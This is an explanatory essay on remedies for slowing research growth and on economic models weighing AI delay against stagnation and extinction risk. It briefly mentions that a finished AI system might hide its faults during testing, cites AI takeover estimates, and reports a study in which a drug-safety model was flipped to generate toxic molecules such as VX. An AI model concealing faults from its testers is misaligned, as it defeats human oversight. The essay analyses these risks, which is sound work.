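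By then, though, many of them could be doing research at home. China and India each have more people than the United States, western Europe and Japan combined. Jones estimates that a threefold to sevenfold rise in the number of researchers worldwide, as poorer countries developed, could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Patent applications per person in developing countries rose from 1% of the rich-country rate in 1985 to 25% in 2015, mostly because of China.

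According to the UN projections that Kenny used, China will lose 160 million working-age people by 2050, and the five countries that file 93% of the world's domestic patent applications will together lose 184 million. The number of working-age people with some education after secondary school doubled between 2000 and 2020, but may grow by only 58% over the next twenty years. India and Africa would therefore have to supply most of the increase.

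### Running research better

The world spends about 2.6% of its output on research and development, and a few countries spend 5% or more. The simplest way to raise this share is a tax credit, which lets companies deduct part of their research spending from their tax bills. Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Heidi Williams (2019) reviewed the evidence and concluded that making research 10% cheaper through the tax system eventually raises spending on it by at least 10%.

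Some of that spending buys no extra research. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese tax cut for companies that did enough research, and estimated that about a quarter of the research these companies reported was other expenses relabeled as research. Austan Goolsbee (1998) found that much of the American government's extra research money went into higher pay for existing scientists. He calculated that ignoring this makes research subsidies look 30 to 50% more effective than they are. More money works best when there are more people to hire, so this remedy depends partly on the first one.

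Small grants to young companies have a good record. Sabrina Howell (2017) compared firms that narrowly won or narrowly missed research grants from the US Department of Energy. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. A second grant, of about $1 million, had little effect. A government could therefore get more from the same budget by giving more small grants and fewer large ones.

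It might also fund younger people. In 1980, researchers under 35 received 21% of the grants from the National Institutes of Health, America's main funder of medical research. Kenny reports that they now receive less than 2%, while the share going to people over 65 has risen from under 1% to nearly 10%. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that when a star scientist died early, newcomers moved into the field and wrote heavily cited papers. Apparently they had been reluctant to challenge the star, or unable to get money to do so.

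Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) had earlier studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for years and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced far more papers that were heavily cited than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, and also more that were hardly cited. Because the institute chooses its scientists carefully, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of its funding from the effect of its selection.

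Governments have started to experiment with research funding. Britain set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2023 with £800 million to spend on risky projects. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded small grants by lottery among the applications its reviewers consider good enough. A trial like this can show within a year or two whether a lottery saves time or spreads money more widely, but finding out whether the lottery leads to better discoveries takes much longer.

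Better methods that made each researcher 20% more productive would affect the ceiling about as much as having 20% more researchers. Increases in research budgets are also easy to reverse. In 2025 the American government proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health by about 40%.

### Permits, competition and housing

One of the best measurements of the effects of broad institutional reform comes from Australia. In the 1990s its governments opened electricity, telecommunications, transport and other protected industries to competition. Australia's Productivity Commission (2005) estimated that the resulting changes in productivity and prices raised national output by 2.5%. That gain is valuable, but it is only about as large as one year of ordinary growth in a healthy economy.

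Competition policy can also spread ideas. In 1956 the American government settled a case against the telephone monopoly Bell by making it license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out its rivals. This supports the view that the slow spread of knowledge holds back smaller firms, and suggests that access to patents is not enough if those firms cannot enter the market.

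Some rules have clear drawbacks. Kenny cites a study of 4.1 million phone apps, which found that the European Union's privacy law drove about a third of them out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many of the lost apps may have been poor or intrusive, in which case the economy lost less than a third of the value of all the apps. He also notes that American spending per mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and materials do not appear to have been the main cause. Residents had become richer and gained more say over the route, which made roads more expensive but presumably also better for the people living nearby.

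Permitting is an obvious target for reform. Federal environmental reviews of large American projects averaged about four and a half years in the 2010s, and in 2023 Congress set a limit of two years. Faster reviews help power lines and laboratories open sooner, though projects can still face lawsuits and shortages of skilled workers.

Housing reform has produced larger measured effects. Auckland, New Zealand's biggest city, allowed denser building on about three quarters of its residential land in 2016. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips (2023) found that construction roughly doubled within five years. Greenaway-McGrevy later estimated that rents were a quarter to a third lower than they would otherwise have been.

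The effect on national growth is much less certain. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti (2019) estimated that strict housing rules in productive American cities had lowered the country's growth by about a third between 1964 and 2009 by keeping workers out of the best jobs. Brian Greaney later found errors that had greatly inflated this estimate. In any case, the gain from loosening these rules ends once workers have moved to where they are most productive. On Olson's theory, interest groups would also begin rebuilding the old obstacles.

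### Raising births

Most of the money that governments pay people to have children goes to parents who would have had them anyway. Suppose a country with 100 births a year starts paying $10,000 for each birth. If births rise by 5%, the government spends $1.05 million for five extra children, or $210,000 each.

Programmes that target larger families can do better. Between 1988 and 1997, Quebec paid modest amounts for first and second children and up to C$8,000 for a third. Kevin Milligan (2005) estimated that the programme raised fertility by about 12%, for a little over C$15,000 per extra birth. Russia began giving mothers a large payment for a second child in 2007, and Ilia Sorvachev and Evgeny Yakovlev (2020) put the cost at about $50,000 per extra birth. These costs are low if each child goes on to earn, pay taxes and perhaps invent something. But some parents may have had children earlier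 than planned without having more in total, which would make a programme look more effective at first than it is.

Payments to parents did less to raise birth rates in other countries. The Czech Republic doubled its birth allowances and parental leave benefit in 2007, and its birth rate was unchanged four years later, according to Kenny. Singapore pays bonuses for second and later children, and its fertility rate has since fallen below 1.

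Childcare also raises birth rates. Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues (2010) estimated that as the share of Norwegian preschool children with a childcare place rose from zero to 60%, women had 0.5 to 0.7 more children each. That is an unusually large effect. But Norway now has places for nearly all its young children, so it cannot use the same remedy again, and its fertility rate is still only about 1.4. Longer parental leave has a smaller effect. Rafael Lalive and Josef Zweimüller (2009) found that Austria's extension of leave from one year to two in 1990 led to about three additional children per hundred mothers over the next ten years.

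Fernández-Villaverde puts housing first. On the Works in Progress podcast, he described a Brazilian lottery for public housing in which winners had 0.5 more children on average than losers. The lottery is good evidence because winners were chosen by chance, but they received a subsidised home, and a family that benefits only from slightly lower rents would probably respond less. He favours building more housing anyway, since people would be better off even if they had no extra children.

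He also thinks many people spend too long at university, particularly in the humanities, and start families late as a result. Shortening courses might raise births, but a country that needs more scientists cannot do this for everyone.

Hungary and South Korea have tried harder than most countries to raise birth rates. Hungary's government says it spends about 5% of national income on families, including cheap loans and tax exemptions for mothers. The country's fertility rate rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, then fell to about 1.3 in 2025. South Korea spent more than 280 trillion won, or about $200 billion, between 2006 and 2021 while its fertility rate kept falling. Its small recovery to 0.80 in 2025 came partly from weddings delayed by the pandemic and from an unusually large generation reaching its early thirties.

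An increase of 0.2 children per woman would be a good result for policies of this kind. From a starting rate of about 1.55, it would slow the long-run decline in population from 1% to 0.6% a year and raise Jones's ceiling from 1.6 to 1.8. A child born in 2026 will not do research until about 2051, and until then she needs care and teaching from adults who could have been doing something else.

### Embryos, genes and longer careers

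Lifland expects some country to try cloning and genetic enhancement if growth falters. Parents using IVF can already choose between embryos by their genetic scores. Several American companies sell scores for disease risk, and at least one offers predictions of intelligence.

The gains from embryo selection are small so far. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) had calculated 11.5 points, but they assumed much more accurate scores than were available then or are now. Raising the average by 2.5 points would increase the share of children with an IQ above 145 by about 70%. But only about 2.6% of American babies come from IVF, so even if all their parents did this, the number of American children above 145 would rise by less than 2%. IQ is also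 only a rough guide to who will make discoveries.

Gene editing could in principle change an embryo instead of choosing one. Doctors can now edit faulty genes in some patients' bodies, but the patients' children do not inherit these changes. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody can safely change so many in an embryo. Even a single edit may hit the wrong place or reach only some cells. In 2025, international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on edits that children would inherit.

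Human cloning is closer to being possible. Lifland quotes the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, who said in 2018 that there was technically no barrier to cloning people. Poo's institute in Shanghai had just cloned two monkeys, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Few people would accept that failure rate for human pregnancies. A clone of a great physicist would also grow up in a different home and century, and might not choose physics.

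Even safe methods raise ethical objections. A child cannot consent to being designed, and she may suffer from her parents' or government's expectations. If only the rich can afford enhancement, it could entrench inequality. A state programme would remind people of twentieth-century eugenics. Supporters reply that parents already shape their children through schooling and choice of partner. That reply is stronger for voluntary embryo selection than for a government that clones scientists to compete with its neighbours.

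Such a government would also have to wait at least 25 years for the first results, far longer than most politicians stay in office. Lifland's point is therefore more convincing as a reason to think a centuries-long stagnation would end than as a plan for preventing one. In three centuries, some country might well try, and its rivals would have time to see whether it worked.

Longer working lives would help sooner. If a typical research career ran from age 30 to 75 instead of 65, each generation would do about 29% more research, which would raise the ceiling to 1.7. Since 1994, when American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70, the share of professors over 70 has risen from 1% to an average of 14%, according to Kenny. But older scientists may block younger ones, as Azoulay's work on the deaths of star scientists suggests. Drugs that slow ageing might keep people healthy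 and inventive for longer. Rapamycin extends the lives of mice by roughly a tenth, but no drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people.

### AI built for one task

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked out about 200,000 structures by experiment in half a century. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, many of them accurately enough to guide research. It cannot hold a conversation or plan an attack, so it is close to the kind of AI that people who fear general AI would like to keep.

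Its success depended on unusually favourable conditions. Biologists had spent decades filling a public database with known structures, and a computer could score each prediction against them. Weather forecasting has similar advantages, and specialised AI now produces some forecasts better and much faster than older methods do. Few other fields have so much clean data and such a clear measure of success. Each new tool also needs its own team of experts.

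Faster prediction also does not shorten the other stages of a project. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, average lung capacity improved in those taking the highest dose and declined slightly in those taking a placebo. The drug still needed larger trials, which take years.

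In Benjamin Jones's model, if specialised tools did a tenth of all research work instantly, research would go at most 1.23 times as fast. That would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to about 1.7. If they did a fifth, research would go at most 1.56 times as fast, and the ceiling would be about 1.8. Systems that did most of a scientist's work would achieve far more, but they would no longer be specialised in any useful sense.

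A ban on the most powerful AI need not rule out most of these tools. AlphaFold 2 took several hundred times less computing to train than the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. But the largest version of ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, slightly exceeded the limit and would have needed an exception. More tools may exceed it, because improving them takes a lot of computing. Kenny cites an estimate that computing power accounts for 49 to 94% of computers' progress in areas such as weather prediction, protein folding and chess, and that steady gains have required exponentially more of it.

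Specialised AI can also be dangerous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) took a model that helped chemists avoid toxic drugs and set it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A government that banned general AI would still need to control some narrow tools in biology and chemistry.

### Enough for a delay, but perhaps not for a ban

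The table ranks the remedies by how much they might raise the ceiling on technology. The effect sizes are illustrative and assume that each remedy succeeds. The first two remedies overlap because research money mostly pays for researchers.

| Remedy | Possible size | Speed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More researchers | Ceiling rises from 1.6 to 2.3 if their share of the population rises sixfold | A few years for migration, decades for the rest | Growth fades once the share stops rising |
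| Better-funded and better-run research | Up to 1.9 if effective research effort doubles | About 2 to 10 years | As long as governments keep paying |
| Raising births | 1.8 with 0.2 more children per woman | At least 25 years | Removes the ceiling only if fertility returns to replacement |
| Specialised AI | 1.7 to 1.8 if it does 10 to 20% of research work | Years | Tools remain useful, but each speeds up only some tasks |
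| Biological means | 1.7 from ten more years of work, very little yet from embryo selection | Years for later retirement, at least 25 for genetic methods | Inherited changes could last and build up |
| Institutional reform | A few per cent more output | Years | One-time gain that interest groups can undo |

Together, these remedies could postpone stagnation for a long time. In Jones's model, if population starts shrinking by 1% a year today and nobody responds, technology will be growing by only 0.13% a year a century from now. Now suppose that the share of people doing research rises sixfold over 90 years, women have 0.2 more children on average, careers last ten years longer and specialised AI does a tenth of research work. Growth after a century is then about 0.5% a year, and it takes about 200 years to fall to 0.13%. The ceiling on technology rises from 1.6 to about 3.3 times today's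 level.

This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the extra children, longer careers and AI tools all take effect immediately. It is also pessimistic, because it treats world population as already shrinking, which will probably not happen for about thirty years. The remedies gain roughly a century but do not remove the ceiling.

A century is more than enough time for most proposed delays to AI. Someone who wants to wait ten or twenty years for better safety research needs only enough scientists and money to build AI afterwards, not a permanent cure for stagnation. The remedies matter most if AI needs sixty or seventy more years of progress, because they could keep research going long enough to build it.

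Supporters of an indefinite ban, by contrast, would need fertility to return to replacement, or biological enhancement to go on improving people for generations. Even with a stable population, annual growth in Jones's model drops to 0.25% after a century. The ban's supporters would also have to persuade governments to act. Most of these remedies have been available for decades, but few countries have seriously tried more than one or two.

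## The yearly cost of stagnation against the risk reduction bought by delay

Delaying advanced AI can lower incomes and prolong exposure to any dangers AI would have removed. Suppose that growth has slowed to 1% a year and that AI would bring it back to 2%. A ten-year delay then leaves people about 9% poorer than they would have been, and a fifty-year delay about 39% poorer. The two harms need separate calculations, because nobody can add a loss of income to a chance of extinction without first deciding how much income a given reduction in that chance is worth.

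Only the stagnation that a delay causes or prolongs counts against the delay. Suppose growth slows to 1% in 2035 regardless of AI policy. AI would have arrived in 2040 and restored growth, but governments postpone it until 2042. The five slow years before 2040 happen either way, and the delay adds two more, which cost about 2% of income. Citing a century of decline as an objection to a two-year pause therefore overstates the harm, because the pause causes only two of those years.

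A pause could also do some economic damage. Bostrom suggests it might lead to a recession and general pessimism, so that people come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources. That damage counts against delay, though a recession usually lasts a year or two, much less time than stagnation.

### When waiting stops paying

Binder (2021), whose timing model Bostrom calls minimalist, considers only survival. In this model, advanced AI either causes an existential catastrophe or removes every other danger. Let m be the background hazard rate, q₀ the risk of catastrophe if people build AI today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. After T years of waiting, the AI risk is q = q₀e^(−rT). The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the AI is

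W(T) = e^(−mT) × (1 − q₀e^(−rT)).

Waiting a little longer lowers the AI risk at a rate of rq per year. It also exposes the world to the background hazard, at a cost of m(1 − q) per year, since a catastrophe during the wait destroys only the chance of success that was left. Waiting therefore improves the odds as long as rq is greater than m(1 − q), which is the same as

q > m / (m + r).

People should build AI when its risk has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the yearly background hazard and r is the yearly rate at which AI risk falls. If m is 0.1% and r is 10%, that level is about 1%. At that point, another year of research reduces AI risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is no more than the background hazard of waiting that year. If AI risk starts at 10%, it takes 23 years to fall to 1%.

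Stagnation could shorten the best wait by making the world more dangerous. If it raised the background hazard by half, to 0.15% a year, people should build AI once its risk has fallen to about 1.5%, after 19 years instead of 23. Building immediately at a 10% risk would be justified only if the background hazard were above about 1.1% a year, which would give the world only a one-in-three chance of lasting a century. Specialists' estimates of nuclear and biological extinction risk imply a hazard of 0.02% a year, at which the best wait is 39 years.

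These results depend heavily on r. If AI risk falls by only 2% a year, a background hazard of 0.22% is enough to justify building immediately at a 10% risk. Nobody has measured r, so people using the model have to assume a value for it.

McAleese instead guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. Because this yearly reduction never shrinks, waiting keeps raising the chance of survival until the AI risk is gone, unless the background hazard is above about 1% a year. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting the full fifty years raises the chance of survival from 50% to 95%. McAleese says his estimates are very uncertain, but argues that they only need to be roughly the right size, because other risks are so much smaller. Ord's figures for natural disasters,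 nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics add up to about 0.003% a year.

McAleese thinks the best reason to hasten advanced AI is that other dangerous inventions might arrive first. Synthetic biology, for example, could one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, and a safe superintelligence might help people prevent it. But this reason is weaker for anyone who expects stagnation, because if invention nearly stops, new weapons will come slowly too.

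Stagnation could slow safety research too, since a poorer world with fewer scientists might have less money for experiments and fewer people to run them. If r fell from 10% to 2% while the background hazard was 0.15%, the best wait would still be about 18 years, but it would reduce AI risk only from 10% to 7%. Such a slowdown is less likely over a few years than over generations. McAleese notes that the number of safety researchers had grown significantly in the years before he wrote, and a small field can keep growing for a long time while the total number of scientists falls.

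### Two years, ten years, fifty years or never

The table gives the chance of surviving both the delay and the arrival of AI if AI risk starts at 10%. In the second column, stagnation adds no danger. In the third, it raises the background hazard, and in the fourth it also slows safety research.

| Delay | Hazard 0.1%, AI risk falls at 10% a year | Hazard 0.15%, AI risk falls at 10% a year | Hazard 0.15%, AI risk falls at 2% a year |
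|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 years | 91.6% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| 10 years | 95.4% | 94.9% | 90.4% |
| 50 years | 95.1% | 92.7% | 89.4% |
| Never build AI | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

On the assumptions in the second column, a two-year delay increases safety by about 1.8 percentage points and adds about 0.2 points of background risk. Stagnation barely changes this, because the trends behind it are slow. Even with a ten-year delay, birth rates during the delay don't affect the number of researchers at its end, since the children are still at school. Slower safety research makes much more difference, but in the table both delays remain slightly better than none.

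A fifty-year delay is long enough for those children to matter. By its end, if population were shrinking by 1% a year, technology in Jones's growth model would be about a fifth below the level it would have reached with growing research effort. The delay would also move AI due in 2032 to 2082, which is before Hanson's deadline of about 2097, and AI due in 2050 to 2100, which is after it.

The table assumes that people can still build AI when the delay ends. If there were a 10% chance that they no longer could, and a world without AI would eventually suffer a catastrophe, the 92.7% in the third column would drop to about 83%, making a fifty-year delay worse than no delay.

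This model assumes that the background hazard never falls, so a catastrophe is eventually certain if AI is never built. Any AI with some chance of turning out well is then better than none, however dangerous it is. But if people could make nuclear weapons and engineered viruses much less dangerous without advanced AI, they might survive an indefinite ban. Supporters of a ban need to explain how people could do this.

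The possibility that a pause becomes permanent matters even for short delays. If a permanent ban counts as a total loss, the two-year delay in the second column is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 1.8%. For the ten-year delay, the limit is about 5.6%. The history of moratoria provides too little evidence to show whether a particular pause would stay below these limits.

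### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) weighs income against survival. In his first model, people can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. They decide how many years to run it before turning it off for good.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so it is worth turning on. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to their consumption. They should turn the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the 10% gain.

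How long people run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they run it for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, but face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the AI's risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they never turn it on in either case. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

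His second model is closer to the debate about stagnation. In it, AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people first use it. People must either adopt it now or never adopt it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The figures for 2% growth are Jones's, and those for slower growth follow from his formula.

| γ | 2% growth without AI | 1% growth without AI | No growth without AI | 2% growth without AI, and AI halves death rates |
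|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 40% | 44% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.3% | 12% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3.2% | 7.0% | 26.5% |

Permanent stagnation therefore makes AI worth considerably more risk. If γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 12%. But stagnation does not justify the risks that AI pessimists expect, such as Lifland's 35% chance of a takeover this century. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would be worth only a 7% risk if γ is 2 and the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, because there is a limit to how much a person can benefit from extra consumption.

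These limits come from comparing AI now with no AI at all, but most people who favour delay want to build it later. Suppose that γ is 2, AI risk is 10%, and the economy would not grow during a ten-year delay. By Jones's formula, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by about half a percentage point, or about 1.5 points if there is also a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The required reduction is small partly because people get ten more years of life before they face the risk. Safety research that cuts the remaining AI risk by only 2% a year would lower it by 1.8 points over the ten years.

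If γ is close to 1, however, the delay would have to lower AI risk by nearly 8 points even without any background hazard. Research that lowers the risk at 10% a year would fall just short of that in ten years. People who agree about stagnation, the danger of AI and the pace of safety research can therefore still disagree about delay because they value wealth differently. Jones prefers values of γ above 1 because, at 1 or below, his model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth, which he finds unappealing.

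The last column of the table shows that longer lives matter more than faster growth once γ is 2 or higher. Extra income loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not, at least in this model. Jones finds that caring more about future generations can strengthen this effect. When he gives the future much more weight and sets γ at 2, infinite wealth alone justifies only a 3% risk, but infinite wealth with half the death rate justifies about 91%.

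That last figure depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so when people live longer, more of them are alive at once. In a simpler example, a million people are born every year and live to 100 on average, which gives a population of 100 million. If AI doubles their lifespans, the population is 200 million, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept nearly a 50% risk of extinction to get there. Someone who does not think a larger population is better in itself has much less reason to accept that risk.

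### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out and asks what would give people now alive the longest and best lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI cured ageing, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, and would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it increases their life expectancy if

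(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives instead, Bostrom calculates that the limit would be 33%.

The same people might do better to wait for a safer AI. Bostrom calculates how long they should wait much as Binder does, but uses each person's own chance of dying as the background hazard. With 40 years left on average, that is about 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% used for humanity as a whole. If safety research lowers AI risk by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk is below about 19%. An AI with a 10% risk would be worth launching immediately, whereas under Binder's rule the wait would be 23 years, and nearly all of that difference comes from counting ordinary deaths.

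Most of the optimal waits Bostrom finds are short. With the same rate of safety progress, people should wait about eight months if the AI risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. They should wait longer if they care less about the distant future. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of only 1% a year, the best choice in his model is to launch immediately if people value all years equally, but to wait 29 years if they discount the future by 3% a year.

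These results depend very little on stagnation. Adding 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier example, shortens the eight-month wait to six months. Someone could accept Bostrom's whole argument in a world with rapid growth and high birth rates, because people there would still grow old and die.

Stagnation would be a stronger reason to hasten advanced AI if it held back medicine. Bostrom notes that people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligent AI if researchers found a way to slow ageing without it. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, fewer people would die during a fifty-year wait than die in ten years at today's rates. People could not expect such a fall if medical research had stalled.

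The best launch date also varies from person to person. Old and sick people may die during a delay, and poor people have more to gain from a transformed world, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off will therefore favour an earlier launch than the average figures suggest.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly until advanced AI is built and slowly after that, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go much faster once people have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, AI is five years away and its risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again. If the risk is 20% today, the best plan in this scenario is to pause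 for about nine months once the system exists.

This argument is about when to delay as much as how long. If he is right, a year spent testing a finished system is worth several years of waiting beforehand. But the rates of progress he assumes are guesses, and a finished system might be good at hiding its faults or too dangerous to test. People who expect either problem will want more of the delay to come before anyone builds the system.

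### What these models leave out

Häggström has criticised Bostrom for ignoring future people, what living people want besides long lives, and their consent. Averaging over people creates another problem. In Bostrom's first calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would regard the second as mass murder. Jones acknowledges that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is similarly equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He says that many people instinctively think the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the risks worth accepting.

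All three models also treat building AI as a single event with two outcomes. But an AI might remove some dangers and leave others. If it could prevent pandemics but not wars, only the risk of pandemics should count against waiting. The weaker systems that people use in the meantime could raise the background hazard, which would favour a shorter wait, or help with safety research, which could favour a longer one.

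A fixed waiting time leaves no room to adjust to what people learn along the way. Bostrom tries to allow for this in a version of his model where people test the AI repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it fails. In several of his scenarios, this testing lowers the average risk at launch by two to four percentage points, but it works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

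The models also assume that one decision-maker acts for everybody, which may not be true. A government that fears defeat in war would care about its own chance of being destroyed, which might be 1% a year. If AI risk is falling at 10% a year, that government should build, under Binder's rule, once the risk reaches about 9%, though the best level for humanity is 1%. Safety research could then even do harm, because lowering the risk from 12% to 8% would lead the government to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited.

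*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AI as capable as people. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though building such AI has a negative expected value. In that case, companies may build AI too early whether or not the economy is stagnating, and calculating the best date will not stop them. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves to caution, and a careful public competitor can each help in some circumstances.
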